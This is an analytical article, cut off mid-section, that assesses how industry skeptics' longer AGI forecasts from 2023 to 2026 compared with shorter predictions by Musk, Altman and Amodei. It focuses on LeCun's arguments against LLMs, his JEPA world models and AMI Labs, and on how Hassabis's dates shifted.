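# Skeptical technology executives' longer AGI timelines and how they fared, 2023–2026

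## The forecasts and the people who made them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Between 2023 and 2026 the heads of several technology companies predicted that it would arrive within about five years, and some said one or two. Other senior people in the industry disagreed. Some gave later dates, and others thought AGI was a poor subject for predictions. The best known of these skeptics were Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis, Andrew Ng, Satya Nadella and Arthur Mensch. As of 5 December 2026, Elon Musk's early date has passed, Sam Altman's latest is less than four weeks away, and most of the longer forecasts are for dates still years away.

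Nearly all of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers set those numbers mainly by training it to predict the next piece of text across a large part of what people have put on the internet. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei describes how training changed. Until 2023, companies mostly expanded the text-prediction stage. In 2024, they began to emphasize a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write out chains of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning helped most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding.

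Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and was among the first to document "scaling laws", the finding that more training gives smoothly better results. To illustrate, he says a model costing $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. His forecast roughly extends this trend. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he granted that it might not. LeCun, by contrast, argued in a talk covered in The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) that LLMs can never reach human level unless their designers change the architecture, because most human knowledge is not language.

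### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI, and the people in this dispute were not always predicting the same thing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its charter. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports an interview in which Hassabis gave his own definition, adding "And I mean all". He has elsewhere asked for consistency too, since current models are very good at some things and surprisingly weak at others. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the reading of the term that he considers reasonable.

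| Whose definition | What AGI is | What would show it had not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | People still do better at half or more of paid work |
| Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, at a consistent standard | One human ability is missing, or performance is erratic |
| Ng | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | One such task is still beyond it |

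An AI that did three quarters of all paid work better than people do would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "most." It could still fail to meet Hassabis's and Ng's definitions, which require "all," because of a single persistent weakness. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about such a system and disagree about whether it was AGI.

Ng thinks companies exploit the loose definition of AGI. Businesses that hype AGI as a few quarters away, he writes, usually justify it by setting a much lower bar. He is right at least that the term can be defined very loosely. TIME reported in January 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition in their contract. That definition, which does not measure intelligence, is met once OpenAI has a system capable of earning the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, then $100 billion.

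Ng's proposed remedy is a "Turing-AGI Test", which an AI might pass while still falling short of his definition of AGI. A judge designs several days of work that the AI has not seen before, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls, and the AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. The whole test is done on a computer with an internet connection, but Ng's examples of intellectual tasks include learning to drive a truck, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

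Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. It does not need a body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. His definition requires more intellectual ability than OpenAI's and less physical skill than Ng's.

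None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but once they are climbing through thin mist, they cannot agree on whether they are inside it. Ord concludes that the concept is useful from a distance and much less useful close up. OpenAI also seems to find the concept less useful now. Altman, its chief executive, told Bloomberg around the start of 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles with less about AGI and more about present concerns.

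### The dates the skeptics were answering

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, made the boldest forecast on 8 April 2024, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports the wording that people usually quote. HeraldLIVE (2024) reports a looser one, in which the forecast extends to the spring of 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made his forecast in November 2023, and Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* quotes him at length.

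Altman has offered several dates. The earliest in the table concerned superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, and comes from a blog post that Morris (2024) quotes in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. The next is from the Bloomberg interview, and the last is from an August 2026 interview with TIME, which Lockwood quotes in a set of notes on superintelligence.

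| Who and when | Forecast | Falls due | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, November 2023 | AI that does about as well as a normal human on tests of "basic intelligence", within five years | November 2028 | Not due, and arguably met early |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, same interview | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
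| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2033, if "a few" means two or three | Unresolved |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term | January 2029 | Unresolved |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026–2027 | End of 2027 | Unresolved |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal OpenAI system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Unresolved |

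Calling Musk's forecast a miss takes some judgment, because "smarter" is vague. Still, the people with the most reason to announce such a system did not think they had one. Amodei was writing of powerful AI as a future technology in January 2026, and in August Altman told TIME that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI. The Irish Times (2024) reports that Musk made his forecast conditional on there being enough electricity and hardware. He did not say how much would be enough, so nobody can use the condition to excuse the forecast or to hold him to it.

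In the same interview he predicted that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of all humans combined within five years, or by April 2029. In July 2026 he told The Economist, in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that this would happen in about five years. In a little over two years, his predicted date had moved back by about as much.

Amodei hedged his forecasts far more than press coverage usually showed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* noted that his late 2024 essay said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take "much longer". TIME shortened statements like this to AI that could outsmart humans by 2026, which gives the earliest date and omits the rest of the range. Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened.

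Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has moved a little, though. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, which makes the earliest date 2027. His most useful statement for judging his accuracy is from February 2025. Ord quotes him as saying that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030, so he will have been badly wrong if none exists by the end of that year.

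Huang set the lowest bar of the four, a normal human's test scores. He later raised it somewhat, guessing that in five years AI would do well on every test anyone could think of, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI could pass most human tests*. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, which is well beyond what a normal human can do. Huang went further in August 2026, saying on an earnings call that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

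Altman's AGI date moved from some time before January 2029 to the end of 2026. The new forecast is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot try an internal system and Altman decides what "he would call AGI". On 2 December, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported him describing OpenAI's next class of models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. That description does not settle whether the August forecast was right.

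The largest survey of AI researchers at the time, with over 2,700 participants, put the chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027 at 10%, according to TIME. Doubt about Musk's and Amodei's forecasts was therefore not unusual among researchers.

### The five skeptics

- Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the early statements. He is a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and he was a corporate scientist where most of the others were chief executives.
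- Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. He expects AGI in five to ten years and is a skeptic only by comparison with people who said two.
- Andrew Ng founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and was the founding lead of Google Brain, an earlier Google AI group. He puts AGI decades away.
- Satya Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2025. He thinks AGI is the wrong thing to measure.
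- Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that builds LLMs, and used to work at DeepMind. He says he does not believe in AGI.

Motives seem a poor guide to who was right, since nearly everyone involved had something to gain, including leaders with short timelines and skeptics like these five. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*, advises caution about Musk's predictions where he has money at stake. Hogg also points out that Mensch was asking for light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his readiness to dismiss the more alarming possibilities. A company that is behind its competitors in AI also has reasons to say that AGI is imaginary.

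### Dates, floors and refusals

The skeptics made three kinds of statement, which have to be judged differently. The simplest is a date, such as Hassabis's five to ten years, which would be wrong if AGI arrived either sooner or later than that. Ng's "many decades" is a looser date that AGI next year would refute, but that can't be confirmed until many decades have passed.

A floor forecast rules out arrival before a certain date and leaves later dates open. LeCun made one in London the day after Musk's interview, when he said that human-level AI was "certainly not next year like our friend Elon has said". The end of 2025 proved him right. He deserves some credit, though perhaps not a lot, because hardly anyone besides Musk expected it that soon. Amodei, who forecast 2026 or 2027, would also have been right to rule out 2025.

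Some executives rejected the concept of AGI instead of forecasting when it would arrive. "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI," Mensch told the New York Times in April 2024, having described talk of AGI as talk about creating God. His answer should not be recorded as "never", because a forecast needs an event and a time to be scored, and he gave neither. If OpenAI announced AGI, he could reply that he never thought the word meant anything, and the lack of any announcement before 2060 would not make him a good forecaster. His other claims are easier to judge, such as his expectation that AI would force workers to retrain "not in 10 years but more like in two", which at least has a deadline.

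LeCun doesn't fit into a single category, because he made different kinds of claims in the same talk. Along with the floor forecast, he said that "there is no such thing as AGI", because human intelligence is itself nowhere near general. But he was objecting mainly to the term. He prefers the term "human-level AI" and expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, so readers can check his dates for that, which they can't do with Mensch.

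### How "long" timelines became short

Another difficulty is that the meaning of "long" has changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, published in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, on 1 April 2025. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so the world should start preparing. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. To show how bold the short view once sounded, she cites a 2016 post of 8,500 words defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

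Hassabis's forecast is extreme by that standard. According to Lockwood's notes, he expects AGI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, a range that begins at the latest date Amodei gave. Ord's example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A twenty-year timeline like his would have counted as short in the debate Toner describes. Ord also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

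Toner's observation holds best for people close to the technology. One reader objected that timelines had shortened only within the tech circles she knows. The reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". Ng is an exception within the field. Business Insider reported in 2024 that he hoped to see AGI in his lifetime but was not sure he would. In February 2026 he acknowledged that AI was closer than before but still put AGI many decades away, which would also have been considered a long timeline in 2016.

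## Yann LeCun: human-level AI needs a different design

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on neural networks that later made LLMs possible. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. He believes machines will eventually surpass people, but he thinks most of the industry is working on a design that can't get there. His timeline is long because, if LLMs can't reach human level, somebody has to develop a replacement, and improving LLMs does little to bring human-level AI closer.

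### What he said and when

The Decoder's *LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* reports LeCun's minimum estimate from December 2023. The blog post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes and comments on the longer estimate he gave the podcaster a few months later. ETCentric's *CES* (2025) covers his January 2025 appearance at the CES technology show in Las Vegas. He then spoke at Davos, and the World Economic Forum published the transcript as *Debating Technology*. The most recent forecast in the table comes from a lecture on 1 April 2026, which Brown University describes in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

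| When | What he said about human-level AI | Earliest arrival this allows |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "Clearly not in the next 5 years" | December 2028 |
| Early 2024 | "At least a decade and probably much more" | Early 2034 |
| April 2024 | "Certainly not next year" | January 2026 |
| January 2025, CES | Not for five to six years, even if Meta's plan succeeds and meets no obstacle | 2030 or early 2031 |
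| January 2025, Davos | Not within two years | January 2027 |
| April 2026 | At the very best "on a good path" within five years, but not there yet | April 2031 |

Forecasts that give only an earliest date rarely contradict each other. Someone who expects no human-level AI before 2034 can also truthfully say there will be none before 2027, and its arrival in 2040 would make all six statements right. LeCun also told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AGI was still years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), but that remark is too vague to conflict with his other forecasts.

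On Fridman's podcast, LeCun said human-level AI would take "at least a decade", which means 2034 at the earliest. Within a year, at CES, his earliest date was 2030 or 2031. Different assumptions explain part of the gap. On the podcast he expected delays from problems nobody had run into yet, while his CES estimate assumed there would be none. But "at least" should also cover the case where no such problems arise, so either he had shortened his estimate or he had been speaking loosely on the podcast.

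By April 2026 LeCun sounded more cautious again. At CES in January 2025, he had said that with luck, human-level AI could arrive by about 2030. Fifteen months later, he said only that with luck, researchers might be convinced by 2031 that they were going in the right direction. His reason, given at Brown, was that in 70 years of AI research the problem had always turned out harder than people thought.

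LeCun's distance from the short-timeline leaders also depends on what they are forecasting. When the interviewer at CES brought up Altman, LeCun recalled Altman's remark about "thousands of days" and said he agreed, adding, "The question is, how many thousands?" LeCun's best case for human-level AI was five to six years, or about 1,800 to 2,200 days, which is near the early end of Altman's range for superintelligence. In the same conversation, he conceded that purely intellectual tasks might be automated "in a relatively short period of time", given enough data and the right architecture, but he ruled out an automated plumber. Amodei's "powerful AI" needs no body, so a system that could do all intellectual work but no plumbing could meet Amodei's definition but not LeCun's.

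LeCun sets yet another standard for intelligence. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he describes it as the ability to accomplish new tasks and solve new problems without prior training, not a collection of skills. He argued at CES that for any task with a benchmark, engineers can build a specialized system that beats it. This is a reasonable worry about tests, but it also makes his position hard to refute, since he could attribute almost any high score to specialization. But he has named some things that would impress him, such as a robot that can clean a house, or one that learns to drive with 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. He also expects machines to reach the intelligence of a cat or a dog before that of a person.

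### What a four-year-old has seen

The argument LeCun repeats most often compares the amount of data in an LLM's training text with the amount a small child has seen. Both are measured in bytes, and a byte is roughly the space a computer needs to store one letter. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a January 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) put an LLM's training text at 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all.

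A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun counted two million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 million bytes a second. At that rate, the child has seen about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much data as the LLM has read.

Two years later, LeCun repeated the calculation with new inputs in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for the Brown lecture, and the numbers were very different.

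| | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fiber | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual input in bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by the LLM's | About 55 | About 1.2 |

The child's lead shrank by a factor of about 45, but larger training sets account for only a factor of three. The remaining factor of 15 comes from changes in LeCun's assumptions, mostly about the optic nerve. The *Highlights* post had questioned his earlier optic nerve figure in 2024, citing an estimate about ten times lower and adding that the real information content was probably lower still by orders of magnitude. LeCun was already using the lower estimate at Davos in January 2025, where he called the two totals the "same number".

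At Davos, LeCun still concluded that AI will never reach human level "by just training on text", even though his data totals for the child and the LLM were now equal. Equal totals can't show that text provides too little data. His earlier figure, which gave the child 50 times more, at least supported an argument that LLMs were missing most of what there is to learn. Bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge, since by this method a child takes in as many from an hour of staring at a wall as from an hour of watching a carpenter.

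LeCun also makes a better argument. People leave out of their writing whatever they expect readers to know already, and much of that is about how objects behave. He told Fridman that language rests on a common experience of the world, which LLMs don't have. According to The Decoder, he made a related point about efficiency in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, that a child learns about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while machines with comparable amounts of data still can't load a dishwasher. If this is right, training on more text wouldn't help much, because most of it would leave out the same knowledge.

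How much text leaves out is an empirical question. People born blind become fully intelligent without any visual input. LeCun replies that touch has a similar bandwidth, which preserves the principle that minds need some contact with the world but weakens any argument that depends on the optic nerve. Brown argues that a simple training objective can produce abilities nobody designed, much as evolution produced complex animals by selecting for reproduction. He points to LLMs that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and to internal pathways for arithmetic that no programmer put there. He sees no sign that the improvement is leveling off.

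The evidence seems to favor Brown on mathematics and LeCun on dishwashers. That fits Moravec's paradox, which LeCun often cites. It is the observation that things people find easy are hard for computers and vice versa.

### Why long answers should go wrong

LeCun's more mathematical objection concerns the way LLMs write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and feed each one back in before choosing the next. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the material that the model is working from. LeCun's 2024 slides use the letter *e* for the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

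P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 0.01, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
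| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if the formula is correct, it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. As the table shows, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can write ten times as much with the same reliability. Long answers would remain unreliable only if the error rate stopped falling, which the formula doesn't imply.

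The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. LeCun told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption". If a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong and writes 100-token answers, independent errors would leave 37% of the answers flawless. If the same errors all fell in one answer out of every hundred, 99% would be flawless. Real errors probably lie between these extremes, since many tokens are easy, such as the end of a common phrase, and a few decide whether the answer is right.

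LeCun's argument also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. He pictures the correct answers as a small branch of a large tree, and a model that leaves the branch never gets back. But a model can reread its work, notice that a step fails and try again, or run its code and see whether it crashes. If checking catches nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per token, and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises from 37% to 90%. Checking takes extra computation, and it works less well where right answers are hard to tell from wrong ones. This is one reason to expect LLMs to be more reliable in mathematics and programming than elsewhere.

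LeCun's own examples now count against the strong version of the argument. In a lecture at Brown, he said that AI systems can write code and win international mathematics Olympiads. If errors were independent and permanent, a 2,000-token solution would have a 50% chance of being correct only if the error rate per token were about 0.035%. Either LLMs have become that accurate or they recover from their mistakes, and in both cases "doomed" was too strong. His slides for the Brown lecture don't include the formula.

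A weaker version of LeCun's argument is more plausible. He told Fridman that developers can train a model to behave well on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied for any training to cover, and the model may answer them with nonsense. This version is about unfamiliar questions and has little to do with the length of the answer. It still gives no reason to think the failures can't become rarer. His broader claim that LLMs cannot reason or plan doesn't depend on the formula.

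### World models and JEPA

LeCun instead wants a design centered on a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the resulting state. A machine with a good world model could simulate actions and choose the ones that lead to its goal. LeCun says that current AI agents mostly act without being able to predict the consequences, which he considers a bad and possibly dangerous way to choose actions.

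LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to build a world model by training a network to predict the next frame of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next word. In a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun (2026) says he was surprised by how well a simple form of prediction worked for text after he had worked on it for video for so long. He explains that a vocabulary is finite, so an LLM can give every word in it a probability even though it can't predict exactly which word comes next. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible video frame.

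He illustrates the problem with a camera panning around a room. A viewer can guess that more wall is coming, and perhaps a lamp, but can't guess the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. A network that has to predict every pixel must predict these details too, and typically produces a blur. LeCun calls attempts to learn about the world this way "a complete failure".

JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture, is his way around this. Training works roughly as follows:

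1. A neural network called an encoder turns what the system sees now into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene.
2. An encoder also turns what the system sees next into a representation.
3. A predictor tries to work out the second representation from the first, together with any action taken in between. It may also use an extra variable that stands for what the system can't yet know.
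4. Training adjusts the networks to make the prediction error smaller.

The error is the distance between two summaries, so the system never has to produce a picture. The encoders can drop the carpet's texture, because it is unpredictable and keeping it would increase the error.

The easiest way to make the summaries predictable is to make them all the same. If the encoder gives the same numbers for a kitchen and a forest, the prediction is always perfect, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the technical work on JEPA goes into preventing it, for instance by adding a second training goal that rewards summaries for carrying more information. This goal conflicts with making the summaries predictable, and researchers hope that training on both will keep the details that are informative and predictable, such as where the objects are and how they move.

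To act, the system encodes the current scene and the goal, then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. It can also rule out sequences that break a safety constraint, which is why LeCun says such systems would be safe by design. Control engineers have planned in a similar way since the 1960s, as he acknowledges, but learning the model from raw video is new.

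The best evidence that this can work is V-JEPA 2, a system from June 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the abstract of the paper describing it. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given pictures of the desired result, it used robot arms to pick up objects and put them in the right place in two laboratories from which it had no training data. That is impressive after so little robot training, but it is far from clearing a dinner table. The system answered questions about videos only after its developers connected it to an LLM, so some of JEPA's early successes relied on the technology that LeCun wants to replace.

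LeCun himself points out the largest gap, which is hierarchical planning. A person travelling from his New York office to Paris first plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, then works out smaller steps such as finding a taxi and getting up from the chair, without ever planning the whole journey as muscle movements. LeCun considers this ability essential for complex tasks, but "Nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning," he told the audience at Brown. Two months later, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new papers from his own circle supported the aim of JEPA but found current models brittle. All this fits well with a long timeline, but less well with confidence that JEPA will replace LLMs.

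### The forecast that LLMs will be displaced

LeCun has mostly predicted what won't happen, but at Davos in January 2025 he also made predictions about what would. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he gave LLMs a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and said that "within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". He then limited this claim to their use as the central component of an AI system. He also expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge within three to five years, with systems that might have some common sense and could learn how the world works by observing it.

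| Forecast from January 2025 | Falls due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm emerges in three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Unresolved |
| LLMs are no longer the central component of AI systems within five years | January 2030 | Unresolved, with little sign of it |

LeCun's forecast of a new paradigm is the easier of the two to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because JEPA papers already existed when he made it and a supporter could say that the paradigm emerged with V-JEPA 2. At Davos, he first stated the forecast without conditions and later made it depend on Meta's plan succeeding on schedule.

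The forecast about LLMs is much bolder, and LeCun deserves credit for making it. It has a deadline, it concerns products that anyone can inspect, and most of the industry is investing on the opposite assumption. The evidence so far is against it. A year after he made it, Fortune (2026) reported from the next Davos meeting that LLMs underpinned all of the leading AI models. Meta, his former employer, has also moved further toward LLMs, setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. The forecast still has three years to run, and the industry could change quickly once something better exists. But in April 2026, his own company's world models were still in the early stages of development.

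A similar prediction has already fared badly. In early 2024, LeCun told Fridman that many systems would soon be able to plan an answer before writing it, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Models that reason before they answer arrived within the year, but companies built them by applying reinforcement learning to LLMs, which still write one token at a time.

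LeCun can reply that this isn't the planning he meant, since he wanted systems to search among abstract representations, not strings of words. At Davos he dismissed such additions as attempts to "bolt some warts" onto LLMs. If the leading systems in 2030 combine an LLM with a memory, a planner and a world model trained on video, both sides may claim to have been right. A fair test would be to ask which part contributes most to the system's performance, and whether the system would still be useful without its LLM.

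### AMI Labs

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November 2025 that he was leaving. He had spent twelve years at Meta and founded its AI research laboratory. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris and named after the term he prefers to AGI. He is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health technology company Nabla, is chief executive.

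In December 2025 the company was seeking €500 million, or about $586 million (Fortune, 2025). On 10 March 2026, when it was less than three months old, it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Paul and Rooprai, 2026). That would give the new investors a little under a quarter of the company.

The move is good evidence that LeCun means what he says. He had one of the most senior research jobs in the industry, at a company that was putting more and more effort into LLMs. He could have kept quiet and stayed, but he left to work on the alternative.

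LeCun also has a financial reason to keep arguing that LLMs are a dead end. AMI Labs is worth much more if he is right, and he presumably owns a good part of it. When he told the audience at Brown that the industry's hope of reaching human-level intelligence with LLMs was "complete BS", he was also describing his competitors. But his financial interest can't explain where the view came from, because he set out the design in a 2022 paper and was calling LLMs doomed in January 2024, while working for a company that made them. It could more easily explain why he might be reluctant to change his mind now. By October 2026 he was telling Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", though he was talking mainly about the dangers of AI rather than when human-level AI would arrive.

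The $1.03 billion that LeCun's startup raised is weak evidence for the suggestion, in Brown University's report of the lecture, that investors are coming around to his view. It is less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars that LeCun says are staked on LLMs. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia among the investors, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train LLMs. Such an investor doesn't need to think LeCun is probably right, because even a small chance of owning part of the next dominant technology would be enough reason to invest.

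The company's commercial results may not settle the question either. Its first intended customers are manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace firms and drug companies, and LeCun has also talked with Meta about using the technology in its smart glasses. One example in his Brown slides is a jet engine with more than 1,000 sensors. A world model that predicted when such an engine would fail could make a lot of money even if LLMs were still used for everything else, but it would provide little evidence about human-level intelligence. The domestic robot he mentioned to Paul and Rooprai as a later product would be a much better test, particularly if it could clear a table it had never seen before.

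## Demis Hassabis: five to ten years, then about 2030

Hassabis expects LLMs to be a central part of the first AGI, so his forecast, unlike LeCun's, doesn't depend on the industry changing direction. He gave later dates than Amodei and Musk mainly because he thought one or two important pieces were still missing. His forecast moved more during 2026 than LeCun's. In January he said AGI was five to ten years away, and by October he was saying two to three.

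Demis Hassabis cofounded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes him saying at the time that AGI was "close at hand".

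### The dates he gave

*CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reports the earliest forecast in the table, which Hassabis made at a Wall Street Journal conference. The record for 2024 is thin. In August of that year he said that people overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate what it will do in the long run, but he gave no date. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* covers both that remark and his 2025 forecast of five to ten years.

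The even odds in the table come from Hassabis's 2025 conversation with Amodei in Paris. When they met again at Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded Hassabis of that forecast, and he stood by it, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) is the source for May 2026. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* (2026) is the source for June, when he spoke at Stanford. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) covers April and October.

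| When | What he said about AGI | Calendar range |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | About 2026 to May 2033 |
| 2025, Paris | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 |
| 2025, London | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | "Still on the same kind of timeline" | Even odds by the end of 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | "Five to 10 years away" | January 2031 to January 2036 |
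| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, "either plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| June 2026 | "Maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### How far the date moved

Hassabis said AGI was "five to ten years" away in 2025 and again in January 2026. Repeating the phrase made his range about a year later, even as he said that his timeline hadn't changed.

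His two Davos forecasts also don't fit together. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 50%, but "five to ten years" from January 2026 starts in January 2031, so half the probability fell before that range began. He gave both forecasts in the same conversation, so he probably meant "five to ten years" loosely. The 50% figure is the better record of what he thought, since it has a fixed date and a probability.

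Hassabis's central date barely moved in the spring. He had given even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, and in May he expected it in 2030. But he had become more certain of the date. In January he still allowed for AGI in 2035, while in May his range ended in 2031.

Some of the apparent change in his forecast after that comes from how journalists counted. 澎湃新闻 describes the Stanford forecast as a narrower window of three to five years, but three to five years from June 2026 is June 2029 to June 2031, which is what he had said in May.

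In October, Hassabis moved his forecast earlier. The new range runs from October 2028 to October 2029, which excludes 2030, the year he had named as most likely. Its midpoint, April 2029, is a little over a year before the middle of 2030. He said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, points out that news outlets disagree about his previous forecast. Some say three to five years and others give the longer windows he used at Davos and at a summit in India in February, and both are accurate for different months.

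Hassabis's latest forecast is close to his May 2023 one. If "a few years" means three, the middle of his 2023 range is late 2029. His 2025 forecast was later than that, and his latest is slightly earlier.

### What changed his mind

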